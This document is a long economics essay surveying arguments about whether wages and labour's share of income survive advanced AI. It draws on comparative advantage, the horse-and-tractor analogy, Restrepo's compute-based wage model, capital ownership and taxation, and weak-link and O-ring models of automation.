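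One reader answered that AI would be too expensive for such work, because its owners could earn so much by using it for research. That answers the objection about speed but not the one about the cost of dealing with people. Suppose that in Smith's example AI systems handle the bookings, the patient's records and the follow-up. Fitting a human doctor into this takes a quarter of a unit of compute per appointment, but her work saves only a fifth of a unit. Hiring her then loses money even if she works for nothing, and a rise in the price of compute makes the loss bigger. As AI improves, her work saves less compute, so even a hand-over that uses little compute can make hiring her unprofitable.

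*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves a related result for AI that is still worse than people at some things. The paper treats production as a sequence of steps. However much more cheaply a person can do one step, giving that step to AI can still minimize the total cost, depending on the steps before and after it. In an accounts office, for example, a clerk may be quicker than software at matching an odd supplier name, but if software does everything before and after, involving her can cost more than it saves. People are better protected where they can provide a whole service, such as a haircut, with few hand-overs.

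Newman still worries that the tasks left to people could change faster than people can retrain. Smith shares this worry and imagines AI taking over medicine for a decade, until compute has more valuable uses elsewhere. People would then be needed as doctors again, but the medical schools would have withered.

### What happened to the horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but it did not keep all of them employed. Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* reproduces a passage by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who reports that the number of working horses in England did not peak until 1901, long after the railways had taken over long-distance haulage. It then fell from 3.25 million to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but that it would not have paid for their feed.

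Horses remained in demand for most of the nineteenth century, even after railways took over some of their work. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Vehicles with internal combustion engines, by contrast, eventually did nearly everything horses did, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85 per cent.

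The same essay gives an example. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who owns both and has three acres to plough should give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles for hire, twice what the horse could haul in a day. But if the farmer earns less from those 10 ton-miles than the horse costs to keep that day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

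The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but tractors still replaced horses. In the comments below the essay, its writer suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter and the farmer's time, mattered more because tractors did not reduce them. The writer concedes that this weakens the comparison with people, since AGI could lower the prices of far more goods than tractors did.

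Smith gives a similar account of the horses. Food was getting cheaper, but land for city stables and the human labour needed to look after the animals were scarce, and both had more profitable uses once motor vehicles arrived. Horses also took up farmland. Access' *Horse Power* (2007) cites a British farmer's calculation that each horse ate the produce of five acres, enough to feed six to eight people. Smith thinks the resource people and AI would compete for is energy, whose price AI's owners could bid up much as they do the price of land in Barnett's illustration.

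The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people would keep economic value. His longer *What About the Horses?* (2025) responds to the analogy between workers replaced by AI and horses replaced by engines. He says engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, about a hundred times better at every task. AI is likely to be a thousand times better than people at some things and twice as good at others, so people can specialise where the gap is smallest. Even university graduates and other workers are imperfect substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution just under two. The economist Brian Albrecht similarly argues in *You are not a horse* that the horse analogy depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution.

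The case of the horse and the tractor is evidence against this. The tractor is five times better at ploughing and ten times better at hauling, so the two are imperfect substitutes, but the farmer may still get rid of the horse. Readers commented that real horses had unusual strengths, such as finding their own way and reproducing, and that firms could build engines much faster than farmers could breed horses. The same would be true of AI, since raising a worker takes about 20 years and starting another copy of an AI system takes minutes. Imperfect substitution helps people only if the work they specialise in is worth more than their upkeep. Tabarrok acknowledges that people could produce more and earn less if automation made their products so plentiful that prices fell faster than productivity rose.

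Tabarrok's other replies are stronger. People, unlike horses, can drive tractors, so new technology and equipment can raise what they produce. Some people also own the AI systems and can spend the income on other people's services, whereas the owners of engines spent little of their new wealth on anything a horse could provide. Tabarrok names two developments that would worry him: robots that advance quickly while AI's intelligence stagnates, and new goods, perhaps status symbols in virtual worlds, that only AI can make and that absorb most of people's spending. The reply about ownership depends on how widely people hold shares in AI, because a person with no shares benefits only if the owners want to buy what she sells.

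### A limit on AI's use of land and energy

Smith reposted his essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026 and complained that most people had read it as a promise of good jobs for everyone. He wrote that he had claimed only that such jobs are possible, partly because something might limit the amount of AI without limiting people. The limit could be a shortage of compute that money cannot quickly fix, or restrictions on how much land and energy data centres may use. He now describes the post as a case for a restriction of this kind.

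The change of emphasis goes back to an email exchange in March 2024, which Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about output would use land and electricity to keep people alive when the same resources could build chip factories. Smith answered that comparative advantage depends on a constraint that applies to only one of the producers. He had suggested that chips might be that constraint, because the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. Newman objected that the world economy would keep building factories anyway, using the previous generation of technology if necessary, and Smith agreed. They concluded that people will have plenty of work if a natural limit on AI exists or governments impose one, and that otherwise governments can share out the wealth. Newman doubted that any serious natural limit would appear.

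Without such a limit, comparative advantage implies only that people can still save some compute by working, not that they will earn a living wage. An efficient economy will employ them if that saving exceeds the cost of dealing with them and they can live on what they earn. Smith doubts that governments would let people starve while AI consumed the energy. This is plausible, but as Newman noted, it is a prediction about politics.

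If compute is limited, there is a much stronger argument. Restrepo asks what would happen if a small group of workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and produced things the way people did before AGI. In a competitive economy, such a move cannot raise total output, so these workers must already add at least as much to output outside the zone as they would inside it. Total wages therefore cannot fall below their level before AGI. The proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, its workers have to outbid data centres for them. Smith's proposal to reserve natural resources for people would solve this problem by guaranteeing the zone's supply.

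Restrepo thinks the danger is modest even without a reserve, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, are less confident because materials, space and energy could still constrain the economy. They add that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, which leaves open whether workers would gain from moving to full automation from today's partly automated economy. A reserve would thus keep pay from falling below a certain level, but that level could be lower than what many people earn now.

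A cap on electricity alone would do less than a reserve. It would stop data centres from crowding people out of the energy market, but it would not hold the amount of compute fixed. If chips did ten times as much computation per kilowatt-hour, data centres could run ten times as many digital workers on the same power, and human pay could still fall to the level set by the price of compute.

In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, written in summer 2026, Smith himself asks how well people would be paid for the jobs that comparative advantage leaves them. He proposes either redistributing the income from AI or reserving enough resources for human use. Data centres already use more than 7 per cent of American electricity, and New York and Texas have paused construction of new ones. Smith supports long-run limits but opposes sweeping bans now, because he thinks building data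 centres is the main thing keeping the American economy growing.

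## The view that wages hold up while labour's share of income vanishes

If land and energy stay plentiful, a person's pay depends on how much compute their work saves. Wages could be decent even if almost all income went to the owners of machines. Trammell (2025) observes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers labour's share of it, so total pay could rise or fall. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* describes an economy in which labour's share goes to zero, yet workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI.

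### Adding people and compute together

In Restrepo's model, people and compute can both do any kind of work. The amount done of each kind is

work done = hours of human labour + (compute used ÷ α),

where α is the compute it takes to do what a person does in an hour. For work that no machine can do, α is infinite. The model's first premise is that AGI arrives, which means that α becomes finite for every kind of work. It may still be enormous. An AI therapist might need a vast amount of compute to make up for lacking a human touch, and firms might then leave therapy to people. The second premise is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

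Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when that work expands or becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods and doing research. Other work is supplementary, meaning that its quantity can stay fixed without its price soaring or growth stopping. Hospitality, crafts and design may be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics may be too. As with the medical appointments in the earlier example, machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people can still work alongside them.

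Suppose compute already does some of every kind of work, and a person spends a day on a task that would take a machine 5 units of compute. Her work frees those 5 units for use elsewhere, so the economy produces as much as it would with 5 more units of compute and one person fewer. Everyone's work converts into compute in this way. People earn the most by doing whatever saves the most compute, and if H people each save at most c units a day, the economy has the equivalent of Q + H × c units. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so output is proportional to that total:

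Y = A × (Q + H × c),

where Q is the stock of compute and A is the output that one more unit yields. The full model gives each skill its own value of c.

Before AGI, more machines made each worker more productive, because human work was scarce. In this formula, labour and compute simply add up, so more compute leaves a worker's contribution unchanged. One more worker adds A × c, which is the compute-equivalent wage, the value of the compute needed to do what she does. Take 100 workers who each save 5 units a day, and let each unit yield 20 dollars of output:

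| Units of compute | Output per day | Wage per day | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $20,000 | $100 | 50% |
| 4,500 | $100,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 49,500 | $1,000,000 | $100 | 1% |

Supplementary work offers no escape from this ceiling. If musicians' pay rose above the cost of the compute that could replace them, someone would use the compute. Restrepo's explanation for why machines leave some of this work alone is that enough people already do it to keep its pay too low to be worth automating. The argument would change if customers valued human work for its own sake, a possibility that Trammell examines in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*

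The wage is flat in the table because technology is held constant. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AGI does research. If compute grows at a rate g, technology improves at g ÷ β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and output grows at g + g ÷ β. In the formula, better technology multiplies what everyone produces, so wages rise at the same rate as technology. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, wages grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent. Pay would double about every seven years, but labour's share would still shrink towards zero.

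### How far off the limit is

Once machines do all the bottleneck work, labour's share can be no larger than human compute divided by the sum of human compute and machine compute. Human compute here means the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, all the world's computers at about 10^21, and the distant limit on computing at 10^54. With eight billion people, the most that labour could receive is:

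| Total machine compute (operations per second) | If a brain does 10^16 | If a brain does 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
| 10^26 | 44% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 10^54 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

By these figures, an AGI that needed as much compute as a brain could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people if it used every computer in the world. Machine compute would have to grow 80,000-fold to match all human brains combined at the lower estimate of a brain's compute, and 8 million-fold at the higher one. The 10^21 figure for the world's computers is a 2023 estimate, and Restrepo gives 10^18 for 2007, which implies a doubling about every 1.6 years. At that pace, computers would match human brains around 2050 or 2060, when labour could still receive up to half of all income.

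The brain's compute is a stand-in for the compute a machine would need to do a person's most demanding task, which could be much smaller or larger. Each factor of ten in that requirement moves the date by about five years, and building data centres faster would bring it forward. On Empiricrafting, two economists discussing the chapter concluded that work with social or physical constraints would probably keep labour's share above zero for centuries. One of them gave a 71 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and the other declined to give a number.

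### What keeps total pay from falling

The claim that workers as a group do not lose depends on the "no-AGI zone" described earlier. A representative group of workers must already earn at least as much as it could produce there. The proof applies only to the sum of all wages, so pay in any one occupation could still fall. For example, radiologists could lose most of their pay while cooks gained more than the radiologists lost.

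Wages could fall a lot if the zone needs land as well as workers. Suppose that before AGI 10,000 workers produced 10,000 units of output, of which 8,000 went to workers and 2,000 to landowners. If 100 workers move to the zone, they need a hundredth of the land to produce 100 units there, so the outside economy loses the rent on that land along with their wages. The same reasoning then shows only that the group's wages and the rent on that land together come to at least 100. The group's wages could fall from 80 to 10 if the rent rose from 20 to 90. Restrepo points out that people own land just as they own their labour, so their total income from sources other than compute could not fall, but people who rent could still be worse off.

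### When ordinary technology must raise wages

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reach a similar conclusion about new technology in general. They prove that it raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and the data suggest that they do. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the core of the proof to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who imagined an economy with one good that people can either consume or use as capital. Competition drives the price of the good, set at 1, down to its cost:

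w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1,

where w is the wage, r the interest rate, and a and b the labour and capital that go into one unit. With invented numbers, the wage comes out as follows:

| Technique | Labour per unit | Capital per unit | Interest rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.40 | 5% | 1.00 |
| Needs less labour | 0.29 | 0.40 | 5% | 2.00 |
| Needs less capital | 0.58 | 0.20 | 5% | 1.36 |
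| Needs less labour, more capital | 0.29 | 0.60 | 5% | 1.28 |
| The same, with dearer capital | 0.29 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.97 |

If the interest rate stays constant, any technique that cuts costs raises the wage, even one that replaces workers with machines. Savers will supply as much capital as firms want at that rate, so capital owners cannot charge more for it. The gain goes to workers because the supply of labour is fixed.

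The last row shows a case where the result may not hold. If firms all want more capital and savers supply it only at a higher interest rate, some of the gain goes to owners of wealth and the wage can fall. The economist Ben Moll raised this point in a comment under the Digitopoly article and developed it with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo in *Uneven Growth*. In their model, automation raises the return to wealth, which makes stagnant wages more likely and widens inequality. Manning replies in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology* that workers in this case would suffer from too little investment rather than too much.

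Average wages can also hold up while some workers lose heavily. In an earlier and longer version of the paper, Caselli and Manning (2017) allow that demand for some types of worker could disappear, and that only a minority might gain. They can prove only that at least one type must gain. All types gain if people can move freely between occupations, because no occupation's pay can then drop far behind the rest. Manning finds some support for this in American data from 1980 to 2012, when employment in many occupations changed greatly and relative wages changed little. Most of that adjustment probably came from young people choosing different careers, which doesn't help a 50-year-old whose occupation is shrinking.

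The theorem does not extend to digital workers. Caselli and Manning say that if firms could build robots identical to people, labour would no longer be a fixed factor. In their framework, wages would then fall to zero, but so would all prices, and the economy would reach "total abundance". They do not model how it would get there. Restrepo's version is more useful for describing the economy at any given date, because compute is always finite, so its price and the wage both stay above zero.

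### Gradual and sudden transitions

A hypothetical paralegal earns 60 dollars an hour doing filing, legal research and drafting. A machine needs 1 unit of compute to do an hour's worth of filing, 4 for research and 10 for drafting.

Suppose AI can already do filing, research and drafting, but compute is scarce and costs 20 dollars a unit. An hour's worth of filing costs 20 dollars by machine, so the law firm automates it. Research costs 80 dollars and drafting 200, so she keeps both. As compute gets cheaper, the firm automates research at 15 dollars a unit and drafting at 6. At those prices, a machine does an hour's worth of the task for 60 dollars, the same as her wage. Her pay does not jump when drafting is automated. It then falls gradually with the price of compute until that price levels off. Restrepo shows that when compute is the limit in this way, total wages rise throughout the transition,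 though pay falls for particular groups during some periods.

Now suppose that compute is cheap, at 2 dollars a unit, but no AI can draft. The paralegal spends all her time drafting and still earns 60 dollars, because only people can do it. When AI becomes able to draft for 20 dollars an hour, her wage drops to 20 at once, because she has no other task to move to. Restrepo finds that when algorithms are the limit, the loss of a group's last task always brings such a drop. Shortly before it, the group may earn unusually high pay for doing the last work that machines cannot do, so high wages don't show that an occupation is safe.

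Thompson and colleagues expect some tasks to be automated only when algorithms improve, and others only when compute gets cheaper. They also doubt Restrepo's premise that compute will keep growing without limit. Annual gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have made up for some of this slowdown, improving language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms also have theoretical limits, and without progress in algorithms or hardware, costs rise in proportion to the computing used. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that human labour will stay cost-effective for decades in tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

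They have other objections to the model itself. It assumes that enough compute can replace any human quality, which is hard to believe of sport, where people pay to watch other people struggle. They concede that this matters less than it seems, because AGI has to do only enough for the economy to grow without limit. They worry more about the assumption that spending patterns stay the same as people get richer. People in fact shift their spending towards things such as health care, entertainment and education, so the model may misjudge which work becomes most valuable. The model also assumes that workers receive their marginal product, which might not hold if the shareholders of AI firms gained overwhelming political power.

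### Capital that no longer needs workers

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask who would receive the income that labour loses. They start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without end, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose.

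Existing estimates generally put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, put the consensus at 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are for machines that needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel accept them but argue that robots able to work alone would push the elasticity above one. Robots would then stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of income would approach 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel add that wages might still be very high.

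Bond and Kremens show that labour's share could survive even if machines eventually took over every task, provided that they did so slowly. In their model, machines take over a fixed percentage θ of the remaining tasks each year. Labour's share goes to zero only if

θ > (1 − σ) × (R − δ − ρ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, R the return on capital in a fully automated economy, δ the rate at which capital wears out and ρ the rate at which savers discount the future. They estimate that the second bracket is at least 4.8 per cent a year. With σ at 0.5, the threshold is then at least 2.4 per cent. American data from 1970 to 2019 suggest that θ was about 0.9 per cent, which is too slow for capital to take over. But if the threshold is close to 2.4 per cent, automation would need to be less than three times as fast as that to cross it.

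Wages can still rise past this threshold. In the model, if hours of work stay the same, wage growth equals the growth rate of capital minus θ, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, all divided by σ. Korinek and Suh's machine-driven economy, described earlier, grows by 18 per cent a year. If machines took over 13.5 per cent of the remaining tasks annually and σ were 0.5, wages would rise by 9 per cent a year, half as fast as output. Labour's share can therefore vanish while pay rises, even if a few tasks always remain for people.

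In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Albrecht argues that labour's share of income need not vanish, because capital's share could rise from 30 to 70 per cent and stop there if the return on an extra machine fell below what savers require. Fast progress raises the return they require because it makes equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want another 3 per cent, machines must earn 33 per cent a year to attract investment, however many already exist.

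This objection seems weaker for compute than for most capital. A chip becomes obsolete mainly because newer chips do more for the same money, so an investor who spends the same sum each year adds more capacity every year. If chips stop improving, obsolescence slows. The objection could still hold if returns fall for another reason, such as a shortage of land or energy. Albrecht also says that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it, but in Restrepo's model they are perfect substitutes and a worker is still worth the compute needed to do her work.

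### Who would own the machines

In such an economy, people's living standards depend on what they own. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a modest house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to a robot economy. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so most small investors cannot buy shares in them.

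They estimate that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it, could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved equally and earned the same returns. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Gaps between countries could also persist. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment for underused workers to operate, and they can't catch up that way once the equipment no longer needs workers.

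*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives a much more cheerful forecast. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and Barnett is the same writer who predicted wages below subsistence. They still expect wages to collapse but think most people will be far better off, because investments, property and government payments will support them. They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce, and citizens, who alone qualify for most welfare benefits, can retire at 50 on a pension of at least 5,700 dollars a month. They argue that trillions of digital workers could let all of humanity live like Qatari citizens. If American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than 150,000 dollars a year.

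Paying this sum to about 270 million adults would cost some 40 trillion dollars, or about 13 per cent of an economy ten times the size of today's. That is affordable, but it depends on taxes. If the economy grew tenfold and all its income went to shareholders in proportion to their current holdings, the poorer half of households would together receive a tenth of today's national income, or on average a fifth of what the average household gets now. Barnett and colleagues think that even small holdings will probably be enough for a comfortable retirement, but by this arithmetic that would take growth of fifty- or a hundredfold. They admit that people with almost no capital might lead dreary lives or starve, though they consider the risk small in rich democracies. Qatar excludes the people who do most of its work from most of the benefits.

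Economists disagree about which tax would work best. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid it by moving capital abroad. Albrecht objects that savers would invest less in machines, which would lower wages while people still worked with machines. Bond and Kremens find that taxing capital and sharing the proceeds reduces growth less than deliberately slowing automation. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

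All of these proposals assume that people keep control of the machines and the state. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi lists the unstated assumptions behind Trammell and Patel's scenario, including that people rather than AI systems keep owning most of the capital and that property rights last indefinitely. Barnett and colleagues are more confident, because rich people have so far failed to stop progressive taxes and large welfare programmes. But that record comes from economies that needed most of their voters to work. Trammell and Patel discuss the worry that democracy spread because industry depended on workers who could organise, and might not outlast that dependence. They think a society could still keep power widely shared, but that this would take deliberate effort.

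## The view that tasks machines cannot do keep human labour scarce

Some economists think that machines will be unable to do a few essential tasks for decades, and that the people who do them will earn well. Those who expect labour's share to vanish assume instead that machines will eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, calls an essential task that machines cannot do a weak link, because it limits total output however well the other tasks are done. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber O-ring seal turned brittle in the cold, and better parts elsewhere would not have saved it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to computing. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s and inverts a matrix almost instantly, but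 a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### What free software would be worth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used weak links to study AI in 2019 and concluded that bottlenecks might limit growth, though growth could still explode if AI took over both production and research. Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

This view assumes that tasks are complements, so a task takes a smaller share of spending as machines make it cheaper. Computers seem to fit this pattern. A chip has about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income going to computers fell from 4.3 per cent in the dot-com boom to 3.0 per cent recently. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households spend many times more on housing, transport or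 restaurant meals than on computers and software.

Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer the economy would be if machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts. Output Y depends on the amount y of each task through

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = the sum over all tasks of α × y^((σ−1)/σ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and α is the weight of each task. A task's share of income, s, equals its term divided by the whole sum. With σ below one the exponent is negative, so the term of a task that machines do in unlimited amounts drops to zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of what it was, which gives

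new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the outer exponent is one, so the gain is 1 ÷ (1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti also try setting s to a third of GDP, their rough figure for all the work that people could do remotely at a computer.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work |
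|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

They prefer 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, which should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a later article by Jones puts the gain at 19 per cent even when AI replaces half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same figure with an elasticity of 0.2.

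Free cognitive work would include free research, which could help automate the remaining tasks, for instance by designing better robots. These figures leave out that possibility because the formula holds those tasks fixed.

### Pay in the tasks that remain

The gain goes to the inputs that do the other tasks. If cognitive work is free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, output rises by 19 per cent, and the inputs that used to receive two thirds of income now receive all of it. Their income rises by 78 per cent, and it is split equally between people who do physical work and the owners of equipment and buildings.

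The office workers, meanwhile, have lost their jobs and will look for physical work. Suppose there are as many of them as there are physical workers, and they are just as good at the new work. The same formula then gives these results:

| After cognitive work becomes free | Output | Pay of each physical worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 1.00 |
| Office workers find no other job | 119 | 1.78 |
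| All of them move to physical work, with no new equipment | 148 | 0.37 |
| All of them move, and equipment doubles | 238 | 1.78 |

Pay could rise by 78 per cent or fall by 63 per cent, depending on how many people can do the remaining work and how fast firms can equip them. Workers crowding into the remaining tasks also makes wages peak before full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*.

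In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), computer scientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu build a fuller model around this division. Their intelligence sector covers work that people can do remotely by processing information, and their physical sector covers the rest. AI can expand at the speed of computing, but equipment and the number of workers cannot, so extra intelligence adds less and less to output until the physical sector catches up. According to *How might AI shape the future of work?* (Stull, 2025), a summary for the University of Pennsylvania, wages may rise at first as AI makes people more productive, then fall as workers move into physical jobs. Once automation is widespread, further growth of AI raises wages again.

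Complementary tasks do not guarantee rising pay in the long run either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as firms collect data. If tasks are complements, the productivity and displacement effects of automation eventually cancel exactly and wages stagnate. If tasks are good enough substitutes, automation can stop short of some tasks and wages keep growing. This reverses the usual view that complementarity protects wages, because in this model weak links, the tasks that hold back output, give firms a reason to keep automating.

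### Growth since 1950, and two simulated futures

To see how much weak links have mattered, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry has always needed and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

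Over the same period, total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain, rose by 1.2 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti split it as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

The baseline, which combines people's own improvement at their tasks with all other sources of growth, is about −0.1 per cent. The growth is explained by capital's share, which averages 0.35, and by machines improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Automating a task adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Graduates without computers, for example, are probably not much better at inverting matrices today than graduates were in 1950.

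If firms had used ever better machines only on the tasks already automated in 1950, the country would have lost 87 per cent of this productivity growth. That figure depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage would be only 0.1 points a year, and automation would explain very little. The lost share also ranges from 57 to 134 per cent as the elasticity rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

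Their simulations of the future add research, so that automation leads to new ideas, better machines and more automation. In the slow scenario, machines keep their historical advantage over people. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. In the fast scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In newer simulations, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040, while the slow scenario is almost the same as before.

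What happens to labour's share depends on the last few tasks.

| Long-run assumption | Labour's share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| People must always do 3 per cent of tasks | Rises to 100% | Eventually falls to 0.5% a year |
| Human tasks dwindle but never quite run out | Stays near 64% | Keeps rising for decades |
| Machines can eventually do every task | Falls to zero | Explodes |

In the first row, machines become so good that their work costs almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. Pay is then high but grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks. In the middle row, better machines lower capital's share of income and the automation of new tasks raises it, and the two effects offset each other. With a stable share, pay rises in step with income, so in the slow scenario pay in 2060 would also be about 13 per cent above its old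 trend, a modest gain for workers. In the fast scenario, pay would soar along with output.

Today's data cannot tell these cases apart, because in the slow scenario the three growth paths look the same for the next 75 years. The slow scenario is also close to a tipping point. Growth speeds up without limit if a measure that Jones and Tonetti call Φ is greater than one, where

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + rate of automation ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output.

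If people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, automation proceeds at 1.7 per cent, σ is 0.3 and output grows by 3 per cent, Φ is just under one. If automation proceeds at 4 per cent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about two. A small error in the measured rate of automation could therefore change the long-run forecast, though not the forecast for the next few decades.

### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

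A single job can have weak links too. A cook who skips one step of a recipe can ruin the meal. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in his 1993 O-ring theory, in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied rather than added. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies the theory to machines that take over parts of a job. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks the machines have not taken over.

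Suppose an employee spends two hours a day on each of four tasks, which gives each task a quality of 1. A task's quality rises in proportion to the time spent on it. A machine can do any of the tasks, but only at a quality of 0.8.

| Tasks the machine does | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.56 |
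| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.05 |
| 4 | none | none | 0.41 |

Output more than doubles when the machine takes two of the worker's four tasks, even though it is worse than she is at both. She has more time for the other two, so she does them better, which multiplies the output of the whole job. This "focus" mechanism, as Gans and Goldfarb call it, makes her more valuable to the firm and typically raises her wage.

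Tasks that machines cannot do may not protect everyone in an occupation. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers still want only ten calculators, nine of the workers lose their jobs. If lower prices lead customers to buy more than ten times as many, the firm hires. Radiologists are the usual example of a job that grew. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, on higher pay, and attributes this to the other tasks in their job. He expects Uber drivers' pay to fall, since AI can take over everything they do.

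A firm also has more reason to automate the last task in a job than any earlier one. Imas imagines a task that costs 10 million dollars to automate. If the employee who does it has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay her after automating it, but if it is her only remaining task, the firm saves her whole salary. A reader of the article concluded that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

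The four-task job follows this pattern. Suppose the machines' rent is ignored and the employee's contribution is the difference between output with her and output without her. Her contribution rises with the machines' quality until that quality reaches 3, then falls to zero by the time it reaches 4, the quality she achieves with a whole day on one task. Her pay could therefore peak shortly before she became unnecessary. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think-tank, makes a similar point about bargaining. Better automation can make an employee's work more valuable while also giving the firm a better alternative to employing her.

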